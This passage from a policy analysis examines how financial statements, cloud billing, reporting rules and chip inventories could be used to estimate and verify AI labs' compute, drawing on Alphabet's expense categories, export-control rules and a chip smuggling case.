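The expense category Alphabet calls "Alphabet-level activities" looks more promising. The company describes it as mainly shared AI research and development, although it also includes philanthropy, some legal and personnel costs, and certain fines. It grew from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that $15–20 billion a year of it was AI research by the end of 2025.

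Converting $17.5 billion a year into a number of chips also requires guessing the share spent on compute and Google's cost per H100e-hour. If half went to compute and the cost was $1 per H100e-hour, the money would pay for about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks the cost was probably below $1, which gives a higher number, but considers that result "perhaps too high". OpenAI spent only about $8 billion of its $19 billion research budget on compute in 2025. If Google spent a similar share, the estimate falls by about 15%.

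Google has also said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. This sounds like a split between customers' work and Google's own, but the cloud half includes businesses' use of Gemini, Google DeepMind's own model. Epoch AI therefore has to guess DeepMind's share of each half:

0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46% of Google's operating chips

It is also unclear whether "half" refers to power, money or computing speed. The figure is hard to reconcile with a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's compute. Training isn't part of the cloud half, so only about 10% of the total would be left for search, advertising, maps, the consumer version of Gemini and everything else.

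Accounting categories such as research expense and cost of revenue don't separate a narrow tool from an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. Suppose a company trains a translation model and an agent, each on 20,000 H100s for 90 days at $1 per chip per hour. Each training run adds about $43 million to research expense. If the company then sells both, the expense of running them goes into cost of revenue. If it instead uses the agent internally to write research code, the expense of running the agent counts as research expense, as training did.

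The same gap affects rules about safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that enforcing a commitment to safety research requires separating that research from capability research and from serving customers, and that AI labs "do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need". Research expense combines safety and capability research in one number.

Measuring the amount of compute more accurately would not show what it was used for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes "compute accounting", which estimates how large a workload is, from classifying what kind of workload it is. Physical measurements can help only a little with classification. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. It is even harder to distinguish one AI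 workload from another, such as a translation model from an agent.

### How verification researchers would use financial records

Verification researchers mostly want to use financial records to find chips and choose what to inspect. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a "chip directory" of who owns each AI chip, so that inspectors can pick chips at random and check logs of their training activity. Building one requires sales and ownership records, which identify individual chips, rather than capex or depreciation figures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also proposes that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare payments with customs data, much as they already report suspicious transactions.

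Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to other checks because a determined government could forge the documents. An auditor could check whether an organization's cash flows add up, or whether its claimed activities make sense. Their example of a suspicious claim is a major AI company saying it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulation. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $1 billion would rent about 76,000 H100e for a year. They put more trust in whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work and, once the technology is ready, devices that monitor the chips.

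Forging accounts is difficult and risky, though, which may be the strongest argument for auditing them. A company that hides a data center has to give its suppliers, accountants and lenders a consistent false story, and anyone involved could report it. Scher proposes that intelligence agencies use financial information to detect chip rentals and hiring by people or organizations they already suspect.

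Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of options for enforcing export controls. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its annual reports and other public records, a medium rating to auditing cloud companies' billing and usage records, and a high rating to inspecting data centers in person. These ratings are judgments, not test results, but the order makes sense because an annual report gives dollars for a whole company, while a cloud bill can give the number of chips and hours for one customer.

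Billing records would work best for developers that rent their chips, whose own accounts are the least useful. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from a fairly small number of cloud companies, so a regulator could add up their bills to count nearly all of their chip-hours. Avellar and Grunewald note that the cloud companies would have to share information, because a customer could otherwise split its work among them to stay under a limit. Google and Meta mostly use their own chips, so no outside company bills them for most of their computing.

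### Expense tables, reporting rules and chip inventories

A US accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, will require public companies to break down expense lines such as research and development into employee pay, depreciation and a few other categories. It applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first publish the breakdown in early 2028.

An analyst could use depreciation within research expense to estimate how much equipment a company assigns to research. But the figure would cover buildings and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and Meta's would include research on advertising as well as its frontier lab. Companies can describe costs outside the required categories in words, so they may not give a figure for cloud rental. Private developers do not have to follow the standard.

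Compute-reporting rules would be more direct than financial estimates. Under the rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on large training runs, including those planned for the next six months. Owners of large clusters would have reported each cluster's location and computing power. A regulator could have compared those reports with Nvidia's sales without estimating anything from capex.

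The proposal never became a requirement. AGORA's policy database entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists the rule as not finalized, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the October 2023 executive order it depended on as "now-repealed". The rule would also have covered only clusters equivalent to about 50,000 H100s or more, which would have excluded the 23,000 H100s in the earlier example.

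The export rule of November 2026 has a much lower threshold but a different purpose. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide more computing power than the threshold to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster describes a further requirement to report chips that go to US-owned buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. These reports could improve estimates of who holds chips in those five countries, but the rule does not require American developers to declare their workloads.

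Access to chip inventories would help more than any change to financial statements. Suppose a regulator had the serial number of every chip sold to a company and picked *n* of them at random. If 1% of the chips were not at any declared site, the chance of picking at least one of those would be

1 − 0.99^*n*

With 300 chips, that is 95%. So a few hundred checks could reveal a discrepancy far too small for a capex-based estimate to detect. A single missing chip might be broken or in transit, so inspectors would have to follow up before accusing anyone.

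Some of the necessary records already exist. Avellar and Grunewald report that data centers in one US export program must keep inventory logs and send BIS reports twice a year, although the general export rules do not require such logs. Scher suggests going further by placing full-time auditors inside high-risk AI organizations, as the nuclear regulator has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper option is to have several employees sign statements of compliance, modeled on the law that makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Scher expects these statements to fail against a highly competent violator.

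Inspectors would also have to make sure the chips are real. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check visitors' credentials against a list supplied in advance.

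A working chip with the right serial number could still be running undeclared work. To check, inspectors would need logs of what it ran and a way to confirm that the developer had not altered them.
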